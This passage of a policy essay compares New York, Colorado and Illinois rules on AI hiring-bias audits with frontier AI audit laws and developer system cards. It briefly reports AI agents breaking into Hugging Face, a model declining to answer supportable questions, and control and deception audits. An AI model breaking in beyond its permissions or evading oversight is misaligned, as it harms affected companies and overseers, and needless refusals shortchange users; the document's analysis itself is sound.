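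Better phone lines for complaints would have a limited effect, because few applicants know that an employer using an automated hiring tool should have published an audit. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) warns employers that structured reviews are often the only way to detect violations.

The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and it now has more people to carry them out. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Mayor Zohran Mamdani plans to add 71 posts to the department's staff of 450. In September 2026 Levine announced a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases, according to WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026). A month later he proposed a rule to stop companies from escaping liability under the city's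 consumer protection laws by blaming their software. Hoodline (2026) reports that council member Julie Won has also proposed an AI oversight office within the department, where people could complain about hiring, housing and credit decisions.

These plans should make it harder for companies to publish defective audits. But they don't remove the biggest loophole, because an employer could still avoid the law by giving a tool's score no more weight than the interview.

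### Colorado gives up the duty to prevent discrimination

Colorado's legislators were more ambitious. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed a law on AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing, health care or schooling. It required companies that build or use such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". According to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026), they would have had to assess their systems' impact and disclose certain information, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The law did not require independent audits, but companies would have had to look for bias even if no one complained.

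They never had to. Technology companies, business groups and some consumer advocates attacked the law from the start, according to Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux*. In 2025 legislators couldn't agree on how to amend it, so they moved its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado. It claimed, among other things, that the law would force it to change the training and answers of its chatbot, Grok, to match the state's opinions.

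The US Justice Department joined the case two weeks later, objecting to the law's exception for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Colorado Politics' *Colorado’s unprecedented AI law can’t be enforced yet, judge rules* (2026) reports that Harmeet Dhillon, the head of the department's civil rights division, said it was illegal to make companies "infect their products with woke DEI ideology". National Law Review's *The Colorado AI Act Hits a Wall* (2026) attributes the effort to replace the law partly to pressure from the Trump administration.

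A judge paused enforcement of Colorado's AI Act on 27 April at the request of both xAI and the state's attorney general, and Governor Polis signed a replacement on 14 May. According to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), the new law includes no duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. It also drops the annual impact assessments, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

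Under the new law, companies must tell people before they use an automated system in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain it, and the person can ask to correct the data and have a human reconsider. These rights could help a woman discover that software marked her down for a career break, but not whether it did the same to many other women, which is what a bias audit is meant to detect.

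The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) explains that the attorney general can't enforce it until the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. xAI has until 28 days after Colorado adopts its final regulations to file that request, and those regulations were still only proposed in the autumn of 2026.

### More laws but few compulsory audits

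Other states added protections in the same period. California's Civil Rights Council issued regulations on discrimination by automated employment systems, which took effect in October 2025. Employers must keep records of these systems for four years, and a court can consider whether they tested for bias. JD Supra's *AI-Assisted Hiring in 2026* lists the regulations among the rules that large employers now have to deal with. Sheppard also mentions newer California laws on AI in dismissals, layoffs and workplace surveillance.

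Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. They also can't use zip codes as a proxy for race. Connecticut's legislators borrowed part of their framework from New York City, but their law will only require employers to give written notices, starting in October 2027. Courts in Connecticut, as in California, may consider anti-bias testing.

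None of these states requires an independent bias audit. Their legislators are still regulating biased hiring software, but they rely on lawsuits and notices instead of published audits. Bias testing may increase as a result, because an employer that expects to be sued will want evidence that it looked for problems, but most of that testing will be private. The number of published bias audits could therefore fall while employers test more.

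### The missing accusation

Nobody who has studied these laws appears to blame frontier auditing for their troubles. Wright and colleagues blame New York City's law for letting employers decide whether it applies to them and for relying on complaints. The Comptroller blamed a department that didn't follow its own procedures. In Colorado, industry opposition, a lawsuit and federal hostility are enough to explain what happened.

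Federal hostility also weakened New York City's law indirectly. The law sets no pass mark, so a bad impact ratio matters mainly if someone else acts on it. The obvious candidate was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law against discrimination at work. But in April 2025 Trump told agencies to give low priority to cases about disparate impact, where a practice disadvantages one group even if nobody intended it to. An impact ratio is evidence of disparate impact. Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026) notes that the commission removed its guidance on AI the same year. New York State did the opposite in December 2025 and wrote disparate impact into its own employment law, so rejected applicants there can still use a bad ratio in court.

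xAI, a frontier developer, did help defeat Colorado's original law. But it argued that the state was interfering with its speech and business, not that officials should focus on bioweapons instead.

It's possible that New York's council would have repaired its law years ago if frontier models hadn't distracted everyone, but the timing doesn't fit very well. The city neglected the law in 2023 and 2024 and started spending money on enforcement in 2026, when frontier models were still constantly in the news. A draft federal bill from June 2026 also suggests that bias rules don't always fare worse than rules on frontier models. According to Sheppard, the bill would stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years but leave them free to regulate how employers use AI.

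### Doubts about audits among critics of AI

The AI Now Institute argued in 2023 that auditors were too weak to police large companies and that audits could entrench the technology industry's power. Companies that hold the data, choose the auditor and pay for the audit have a great deal of influence over what the auditor measures. A favourable result then helps them resist stricter rules.

Some of what happened in New York supports this. Gerchick and colleagues quote a vendor's claim that its bias audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases". The public version of that audit apparently didn't state the number of applicants in each group. Another auditor decided whether tools had "passed" its standards, and the researchers found no published case in which it had failed a tool.

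In *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits*, Terzis, Veale and Gaumann (2024) see a similar danger in British and European rules for online platforms. They expect traditional audit firms to compete for the work, and warn that standard checklists, subcontracting and tight deadlines may prevent auditors from using researchers' more ambitious methods.

The broadest evidence comes from *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024). One co-author, Deborah Raji, had helped to show that *Gender Shades* changed commercial products, so the team does not dismiss audits. The researchers collected 341 academic papers on AI audits and looked at the work of journalists, campaign groups, regulators, consultancies and law firms to see whether audits had consequences, such as a company redesigning a product or a government banning a use of AI. They call such effects "fairly uncommon".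 On this evidence, the companies that improved their software after *Gender Shades* were exceptions.

The academic papers in their sample date from 2018 to 2022, so auditors were already struggling to turn their findings into consequences before frontier auditing could have drawn attention away from their work. Anyone who had followed this research had good reason, unrelated to frontier auditing, to doubt that more compulsory audits would help.

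## What the frontier audit proposals and laws of 2025 and 2026 cover

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of companies that build frontier models, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Those auditors look for risks of future catastrophes. The state's ban on discriminatory AI in employment doesn't require independent audits, so Illinois relies on job applicants to notice discrimination that may already be happening. New York City does have bias audits, but it was still trying to make them work when Illinois enacted its law.

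This contrast would matter less if frontier auditors also tested models for discrimination. The best-known plan for frontier audits would allow such tests, but the new American laws give auditors no reason to run them.

### What frontier auditors would examine

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues published the plan, *Frontier AI Auditing*, in January 2026. Miles Brundage used to work on policy at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, a non-profit that promotes frontier audits. Some of his 47 co-authors work for organisations that test models, such as METR and Apollo Research, and those organisations would probably get some of the auditing work if the plan were adopted.

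Under the plan, auditors would check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. They would need "deep, secure access to non-public information." They would also examine the whole company, because an auditor who tests only the main chatbot could miss an internal version with fewer safeguards.

The audits would cover at least four kinds of risk:

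1. Intentional misuse, such as cyberattacks, weapons, fraud and sexual images of children.
2. Unintended behaviour, such as a model deleting critical files or escaping human control.
3. Failures of information security, such as thieves stealing a model or its users' data.
4. "Emergent social phenomena", such as addiction to chatbots, psychosis and self-harm.

The plan covers distant catastrophes and the present-day harms of fraud, privacy loss and self-harm, but its list leaves out discrimination. Kyle had made much the same selection in Britain.

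An auditor who wanted to test for discrimination could still find some support in the plan. In their summary, Brundage and colleagues say the second category includes errors that harm third parties because a system has "an unreliable performance profile", which arguably describes a model that misjudges women's CVs. In their glossary, they mention "system bias" as a cause of accidents, though this could mean any systematic error. They also want auditors to check compliance with "applicable regulations", which might include equality law.

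However, the fuller description of the second category covers behaviour that could plausibly cause large-scale harm, so the plan doesn't require audits to cover discrimination. The auditor and the company would agree on the scope in their contract and could leave it out. The audit report would have to list any exclusions, but an auditor might not think to list a risk that wasn't among the four.

Brundage and colleagues give no specific reason for omitting discrimination in their section on scope. They generally focus on harms they can link directly to something a developer did or failed to do. They set aside "structural" risks, such as people gradually losing skills because they rely on AI, though they don't oppose auditing these. Some discrimination clearly meets their standard for direct links. For example, the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues found comes from the model itself.

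The team checked for gaps by comparing their categories with the latest 300 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures. Every incident fitted a category except those that didn't involve frontier AI or didn't cause very significant harm. Bias cases would tend to fall under these exceptions. For example, an old keyword filter that rejects women isn't frontier AI, and one applicant's rejection may look minor if nobody counts the others.

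The plan also leaves out companies that only use other companies' models, which would include most employers. Brundage and colleagues recommend separate assessments for these companies, suited to each sector and use. But they also argue for auditing developers because an improvement to a model benefits every product built on it. Critics of the EU code made the same argument about removing bias.

### How much auditors would see

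The plan sets out four levels of assurance, which differ in how much the auditor has to take on trust:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | The model's answers, some internal information, what the company says about itself | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2 | Months | Internal safety documents, past incidents, some training data, staff in several departments | $1 million or more |
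| 3 | Years | All models, training data and safety decisions | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous | Everything, with unannounced inspections and tests of hardware to catch deliberate deception | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They don't think the top two are feasible yet.

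At the second level, an auditor would see more than New York City's bias auditors usually do, but bias auditors may not need such deep access. For *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho trained 1,650 small models on synthetic data, then trained automated auditors to estimate how differently each model treated two groups. The researchers varied how many questions an auditor could ask (from 4 to 100), how much computing capacity it had, and how much access it had to the model's internals. More questions and more computing capacity improved the estimates more than deeper access did.

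In a second experiment, the automated auditors had to detect when a developer had swapped the model's real answer for its answer to a different input. Seeing inside the model was decisive. So a bias auditor who trusts the company may manage with many ordinary queries, but one who suspects cheating needs the access that frontier auditors are asking for. The models in both experiments were tiny, so the results may not carry over to frontier models.

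Frontier auditors also need to start work earlier than bias auditors. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release can't catch dangers that arise during development, when the developer might already be using the model internally. It proposes giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. A hiring model, by contrast, can't reject applicants until someone uses it to screen them, so a bias auditor loses much less by waiting for the finished version.

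### What counts as a catastrophe

California set the pattern for state laws with SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act followed that December, and legislators later amended it. Illinois' SB 315 uses definitions and thresholds close to those in both laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

All three laws are about catastrophic risk. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state senate passed defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

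- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- commit a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Discrimination can't meet Illinois's definition of a catastrophe, however many people it affects. Suppose employers across the country screen applicants with the same model, and it wrongly rejects 100,000 women for jobs that would each have paid them $20,000 more. Together the women lose $2 billion. This wouldn't count as a catastrophe because the losses come from many separate decisions, lost wages aren't obviously damage to property, and rejecting an applicant isn't one of the three things in the definition.

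The definition also excludes much else. Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report its agents' break-in at the company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the law requires reports only for a narrow set of incidents involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Brundage and colleagues find that the California and New York laws don't cover emergent social phenomena, so the laws also omit chatbots that encourage self-harm. Legislators therefore didn't single out discrimination when they narrowed these laws.

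Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. Illinois will require them every year from January 2028 for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Each developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether the developer follows it.

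The law firm Akerman compares this to American securities law, under which the government makes companies disclose information but doesn't decide whether their shares are worth buying. An Illinois auditor similarly wouldn't decide whether a model is too dangerous. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it carefully.

### The other bills

In its 2025 form, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general license private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have gained some protection against lawsuits over injuries and property damage. The certifiers were to deal with dangers such as cyberattacks, weapons and models acting on their own.

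AB 1405 was about auditors rather than developers. Its 2025 version would require anyone conducting an AI audit mandated by state law to register with the state and avoid certain conflicts of interest. The bill didn't specify which harms auditors should look for, so it would work equally well for bias audits if California ever required them.

The federal FRONTIER Act, which two Republicans and a Democrat promoted when it reached the House on 23 July 2026, would set national rules for advanced AI. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk as requirements, which vary with the developer's size. The government would license competing organisations to verify that developers had adequately reduced catastrophic risk, and could revoke the licence of any whose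 work proved unreliable, according to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for this model.

| Law or bill | Harm it covers | Independent audit | Who chooses the auditor | What the public can see or do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | None required | – | Read the developer's framework, report a safety incident |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Catastrophic risk | None required | – | Read the developer's framework |
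| Illinois SB 315 | Catastrophic risk | Every year from 2028 | The developer | Read a redacted audit report, report a safety incident |
| California SB 813 (2025 form) | Mainly severe risks such as weapons and cyberattacks | Voluntary certification | The developer, from licensed organisations | Sue a certified developer, but with less chance of winning |
| California AB 1405 (2025 form) | Any | Regulates auditors but requires no new audits | The audited company | Report an auditor's misconduct |
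| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Catastrophic risk | Required, with duties that vary by size | Presumably the developer, from licensed organisations | Read developers' transparency reports |

### Who hires the auditor and who can complain

Illinois lets developers choose and pay their own auditors. In the senate's text, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. But an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues warn that letting companies choose their auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries, and they wanted progress towards other ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026.

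The Illinois auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may forbid copying or note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can redact trade secrets and anything whose disclosure would endanger public safety, national security or its own cybersecurity. The copies it gives state officials may also be redacted. The developer must describe and justify what it removed, as far as it can without revealing the redacted information.

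A member of the public can report a "critical safety incident" to the state. Officials must review reports from developers, but under the senate's text they "may" review reports from the public and don't have to. A woman who suspects that a model marked down her CV couldn't report it as a critical safety incident, because the term covers events such as deaths, injuries or a model deceiving its developer. She couldn't sue under the law either, but she could write to the company, because developers must give people a way to contact them.

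Brundage and colleagues also pay little attention to complaints from outside the company being audited. They want companies to have a chance to correct draft findings, and employees to have protected ways of reporting wrongdoing. Their section on fair procedure covers fairness to the company, but not to people who say its model has harmed them.

### Who decides what evaluators publish

In late September 2026, President Trump and leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed the companies to independent reviews, among other things. Trump called it "morally binding". The accord was one page long and did not explain how outsiders should carry out the reviews, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Because the accord was voluntary, the companies were free to decide whether to have their models tested for discrimination.

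Earlier that month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices could carry secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once.

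By 8 October, Anthropic seemed to have softened its position, at least towards some evaluators. It told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new firms until they had established a working relationship. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

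Information that a company has good reason to keep from competitors may also show that a model is dangerous. Evaluators may also hold back without a formal veto. When METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they edited the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI. They said these edits removed nothing else important to their conclusions, but admitted that fear of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected how they drafted and redacted the report.

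More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter calling for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, evaluators also argued that nobody should assess a company from inside while doing other significant business with it. Anthropic's first inside evaluator was Accenture, which already runs a joint business group with it.

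OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, welcomed the choice of assessors but said the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman had promised in September.

There is less reason to keep the results of a bias audit confidential than findings about bioweapons, which might help somebody build one. Publishing a model's impact ratio on invented CVs would reveal little about how the developer trained it. The developer's main reason to keep the ratio private would be embarrassment or fear of a lawsuit, as with employers in New York.

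### Are there good reasons to leave discrimination out?

Auditors need a standard they can check, which is a reason to keep a frontier audit law narrow but not a reason to choose catastrophic risk over bias. An auditor can calculate an impact ratio in an afternoon, whereas there is no agreed way to measure whether a company has adequately reduced the risk of losing control of its models. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026), NPR reports widespread questions about the state of the science. Illinois avoided the problem by having auditors check whether companies follow their own frameworks, and it could have required those frameworks to include a bias test.

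The shortage of experts is a better reason to limit what frontier audits cover. Few people can test whether a model would help someone work with pathogens, and many of the people who understand frontier models own shares in the companies that make them. Legislators might not want to give a small profession more work. But bias auditing already has its own specialists, and frontier auditors could hire some as subcontractors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for other subjects.

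The reasoning for checking for dangers before anyone gets hurt applies to discrimination too. Defenders can say that discrimination is already illegal, and the senate's text leaves developers' duties under other laws, including equality law, intact. But murder, theft and cyberattacks are also illegal, and legislators still wanted companies to look for those dangers in advance. The sponsor of SB 315, Mary Edly-Allen, said she wanted safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs", according to Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen advances critical AI safety measure to address catastrophic risks, increasing transparency*.

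The most convincing reason is that employers, not developers, decide whom to hire. A legislator who could require only one bias audit should probably require it of employers, but Illinois hasn't done that either.

Critics of narrow laws object that paid auditors won't examine what a statute leaves out. This seems right for Illinois, where the developer pays for a compliance audit. An auditor who added a bias test would be spending the client's money on unnecessary work that might produce unwelcome findings.

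*Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* (2026), a guide for companies by the small law firm MS Law Group, says SB 315 isn't a typical bill about bias or consumer disclosures because it "targets something bigger". This is only one firm's phrase, but it ranks harms in the way Buolamwini objected to in 2023.

### Could frontier laws block bias audits?

None of these laws repealed a bias audit requirement or cut funding for bias audits. A frontier law could still do harm by preventing other governments from making their own rules.

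Davis Wright Tremaine describes SB 315 as overriding local AI regulation, but the senate's text reserves only the regulation of frontier models to the state. Under that wording, Chicago could probably still copy New York City's bias audit law, because it would be regulating employers and their hiring tools. A company whose hiring tool runs on a frontier model might argue otherwise. If the courts agreed, a frontier audit law would have directly displaced a bias audit law by blocking it.

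The draft federal bill of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, posed a larger threat. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that it combined a three-year freeze on state laws about AI development with twice-yearly audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. The bill would therefore have introduced federal frontier audits while probably delaying any state law that required developers to test the same models for bias before release.

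House Democrats rejected the bill within hours, and Tech Times mentions labour unions and consumer advocates in its account of the bill's troubled reception. The objections seem to have focused mainly on the freeze. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes the FRONTIER Act as a stand-alone bill drawn from this larger one. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want to avoid a patchwork of state rules, so the same conflict could return.

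The industry has been friendlier to the audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's audit requirement, though not the whole bill. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, Illinois would accept compliance with equivalent federal rules in place of its own. A developer might reasonably prefer one national audit for catastrophic risk to several state laws with different requirements, some of which might cover bias.

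Unions in California had put much of their effort into a different bill, SB 7, which the state's labour federation sponsored. It would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss people. Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, objecting that it was too broad. He did not argue that frontier models mattered more, and he could have signed both bills, so the veto doesn't show that he chose catastrophic risk over workers, as a critic might claim.

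## What developers and outside evaluators test and report

The American frontier laws don't require developers to test their models for bias, but some developers have published bias results for years. If frontier auditing displaced that work, the reports released with new models should contain less about bias than they used to.

For *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025), Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues read the reports that developers released with 186 general-purpose AI models between 2018 and September 2025. They also collected 248 later sources, mostly papers and public rankings by outsiders, and interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

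### How the researchers scored the reports

The researchers scored each report on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content. For most subjects, a report could earn:

- 0 points if the developer reported no evaluation;
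- 1 point for a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for bias;
- 2 points for a concrete result with little explanation, such as a score on a named test;
- 3 points for a result with enough detail about the method for readers to understand it or repeat the test.

For environmental impact and financial cost, developers could also earn a point for technical details, such as the type of chip, that would let a reader estimate them.

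The scoring seems reliable. When two people independently scored the same item, they gave it the same score 85% of the time and rarely differed by more than a point. Some of the researchers had worked on models in the sample, but this doesn't seem to have raised those models' scores. Hugging Face, which employs three of the researchers, averaged only 0.43.

However, the scores measure how much detail a developer published, not how good its tests were or how many results it kept private. Some New York auditors used random scores, and even that method could earn 3 points if the auditor described it carefully.

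### Developers and outsiders

Developers averaged 0.77 points and outside evaluators averaged 2.64. The gap remained in six of the seven subjects after the researchers controlled for the developer, its country and the year. They found no outside evaluations of the seventh subject, working conditions, so they could not make a comparison there.

The two averages aren't fully comparable. The researchers found outside evaluations by searching for terms such as "bias" and "toxic", so a paper that ignored bias didn't lower the outsiders' average, whereas a developer's report that ignored it counted as a zero. Of the 186 release reports, 125 got a zero for bias, and the quarterly figures imply that the other 61 averaged about 2.1. Developers who wrote about bias at all therefore usually gave real results, and much of the gap comes from the two-thirds of reports that said nothing of substance about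 it.

Some developers publish results after a model's release. The release reports alone average about 0.56 across the seven subjects. Later reports tend to be more detailed and probably account for the difference from 0.77. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 a year and a half after releasing the model, by which time many companies could have built products on it.

Only 15 of the 186 reports, about 8%, mentioned the working conditions of data labellers and moderators. Gebru and her co-authors had raised the treatment of these workers in their reply to the pause letter. Outsiders can do little to fill this gap because only the developer knows whom it hired, where and for how much. Frontier auditing can't have displaced this reporting, since hardly anyone was doing it.

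### When bias reporting fell

The average score for bias fell from 1.5 in the first quarter of 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. Both changes could be due to chance. The 1.5 comes from only four releases, and the average was 0.43 in the quarter before it. The 1.09 comes from 11 releases.

Yearly averages are steadier. Weighting each quarter by its number of releases gives these:

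| Year | Releases | Bias | Sensitive content | Unequal performance | Environmental costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 0.94 | 1.71 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.23 |

Bias reporting declined by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while reporting on unequal performance, which a bias auditor would also want, did not fall. But many tests of unequal performance compare how well a model works in different languages, and a company might run those to attract foreign customers. Mistral and Alibaba both scored about 1.4 for reporting on unequal performance and almost zero for reporting on bias.

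The number of releases in the sample nearly doubled between 2023 and 2024. The bias scores for all releases add up to 33 points in 2023 and 43 in 2024. By this rough measure, developers published more about bias in total, even though the typical report contained less about it.

The average for bias fell from 0.89 between January 2023 and June 2024 to 0.36 over the next four quarters. This timing doesn't rule out displacement, because OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US institute test their models before release.

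A change in who was releasing models could also have lowered the average. Chinese developers, who released 52 of the 186 models, averaged 0.25 for bias, compared with 1.09 for American developers. If Chinese developers released a larger share of the models after mid-2024, which seems likely, the average would have fallen even if no company had changed its practices.

That can't be the whole explanation, because Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models, including Llama 2, but only vaguely for its most recent release. The researchers saw similar trends at Google and Anthropic. These are the best signs of an absolute decline, at least in what the companies chose to publish.

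The companies best known for testing dangerous capabilities, however, report more about bias than most. This is hard to reconcile with displacement, because if such tests crowded out work on bias, one would expect these companies to report the least about it. Google averaged 2.0 for bias, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, while the average for all 186 releases was about 0.7. Salesforce, Nvidia, Stability AI and xAI scored zero, and xAI later sued to stop Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination.

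Large companies can afford more tests of every kind, so their high scores don't prove that one kind of testing helps the other. Google and Anthropic may also have cut back from a high starting point. But capability testing can't explain why so many developers not known for it also published nothing about bias.

### What the interviewees blamed

Five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, two for non-profits, two for universities and one for a civil society group. The researchers showed them the trends and asked for explanations.

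One interviewee, who designs models at an American company, said bias got reasonable consideration but was not a priority in the current political climate and was "something we downplay". The interviews took place in September and October 2025, during the federal campaign against "ideological bias". The remark suggests that some companies still test for bias without reporting it, in which case testing has fallen less than reporting.

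Politics can better explain why reporting stayed low in early 2025 than why it fell in the summer of 2024, before Trump's election. It also doesn't explain the recovery in the third quarter of 2025, if that recovery was real.

The same interviewee said that evaluations often happen only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". An academic made a similar point about reputation, saying that companies that buy AI worry more about a chatbot embarrassing them with toxic output than about bias. A screenshot of a racist answer can spread within hours, while a statistical measure of bias such as an impact ratio is harder to publicize. This fits the scores, since sensitive content was the subject developers covered most consistently.

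If companies commonly wait until regulation forces them to act, legal requirements matter more than the number of evaluators. In that case, the EU drafters' decision to remove discrimination from the compulsory list would have done more harm than any shortage of evaluators.

Several interviewees said that bias is hard to measure. Reuel and colleagues counted 465 outside evaluations of bias in particular models, so the academic exaggerated in saying that there are "no evals" for it because it depends so heavily on context. The problem is more that nobody agrees on which test to use for a model that might screen job applicants in one office and write poems in another. A different interviewee complained that inventing new evaluation methods takes a very long time.

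None of the people quoted in the paper or its appendices blamed dangerous-capability tests. An interviewee from a non-profit came closest by mentioning a lack of research staff, but didn't say that the staff had gone to work on bioweapons or hacking. This is only weak evidence against displacement. The interviewers asked about barriers such as time, legal risk and resources, which gave people a chance to mention competing work, but they didn't ask about capability tests. They also found their interviewees through professional contacts, and ten people are too few to represent a whole industry.

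The fall in environmental reporting, from an average of 1.71 in 2022 to 0.23 in 2025, was larger than the fall for bias and is more informative. A developer can report how much electricity a training run used with a meter reading and permission to publish it, without a team of evaluators, so competition for evaluators can't explain much of that fall. One interviewee said companies report nothing because they don't want to look bad on a touchy subject. That reluctance may also have reduced reporting on bias.

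### The system cards of 2026

The study ends in September 2025, and developers have since released much more capable models. They describe their tests of these models in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) begins with the seven most important things to know about the model's safety, none of which is about bias. The first is that Astra can find unknown security flaws and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The others are its resistance to users who try to trick it into breaking its rules, its alignment, the monitoring of its behaviour, the growing difficulty of following its reasoning, its conduct in web browsers and workplaces, and its handling of high-risk conversations.

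Putting hacking first makes sense for a model like Astra. But OpenAI could have included bias further down, for instance under workplace conduct, where it checks for unauthorised purchases and deleted data. An employer might also want to know whether Astra treats employees with foreign names the same as everyone else.

OpenAI reported on several present-day harms. It tested how Astra talks to teenagers about eating disorders, self-harm and four other subjects, and ran long simulated conversations with users in distress. It also checked whether the model repeats factual errors that users of earlier models had flagged. These are mostly harms to the person using the chatbot, a category the UK institute has also kept studying.

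Some of these tests could also be used to test for bias. Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on a set of tasks for health professionals, up from 60.5 for the previous model. OpenAI reports this as a single score. A bias auditor could change only the patient's race, sex or dialect and check whether the score changes. OpenAI already has the tasks and the grading method, so the extra work would be modest.

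Anthropic also puts catastrophic risk first. The summary in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 opens with chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research and the danger that the model pursues its own goals. The summary in the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which came out two months later, opens with evaluations under the same company policy. In September, Anthropic named four hacking tests in its summary for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 to show that these models were its strongest yet at hacking.

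Anthropic still tests for bias. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 briefly notes in the summary that the models' responses on bias and integrity are similar to those of earlier models. For Opus 4.8, there are figures from a standard test.

In tests of this kind, the model reads a short text and answers a question about the people in it. Suppose the text says that an old man and a young man visited a phone shop, and the question is which of them was bad with technology. The right answer is that nobody can tell. If the text adds that the young man couldn't unlock his phone, the right answer is the young man. A model that relies on stereotypes would tend to choose the old man both times.

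Opus 4.8's bias score was close to zero, which is good. But on questions that the text did answer, accuracy fell over recent versions from 88% to 81% to 72%, a decline the bias score doesn't show. In nearly all of its mistakes on these questions, Opus 4.8 said the answer couldn't be determined. The model seems to avoid stereotypes partly by refusing to draw conclusions that the text supports.

Anthropic would get at least 2 points on the researchers' scale for these figures, but one can learn little from them about bias in hiring. A model that answers cautiously about the old man in the phone shop could still rank his CV below an identical one from a younger applicant. A tester would need to give the model pairs of such CVs to find out.

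These cards show that at least one leading developer kept measuring bias while it added many more tests for hacking. The summaries cover bias much less than hacking, but they mostly reflect what a company thinks its customers and officials want to know first. They don't show how many people worked on each kind of test, or whether anyone moved from one to the other.

### What outside evaluators do with their access

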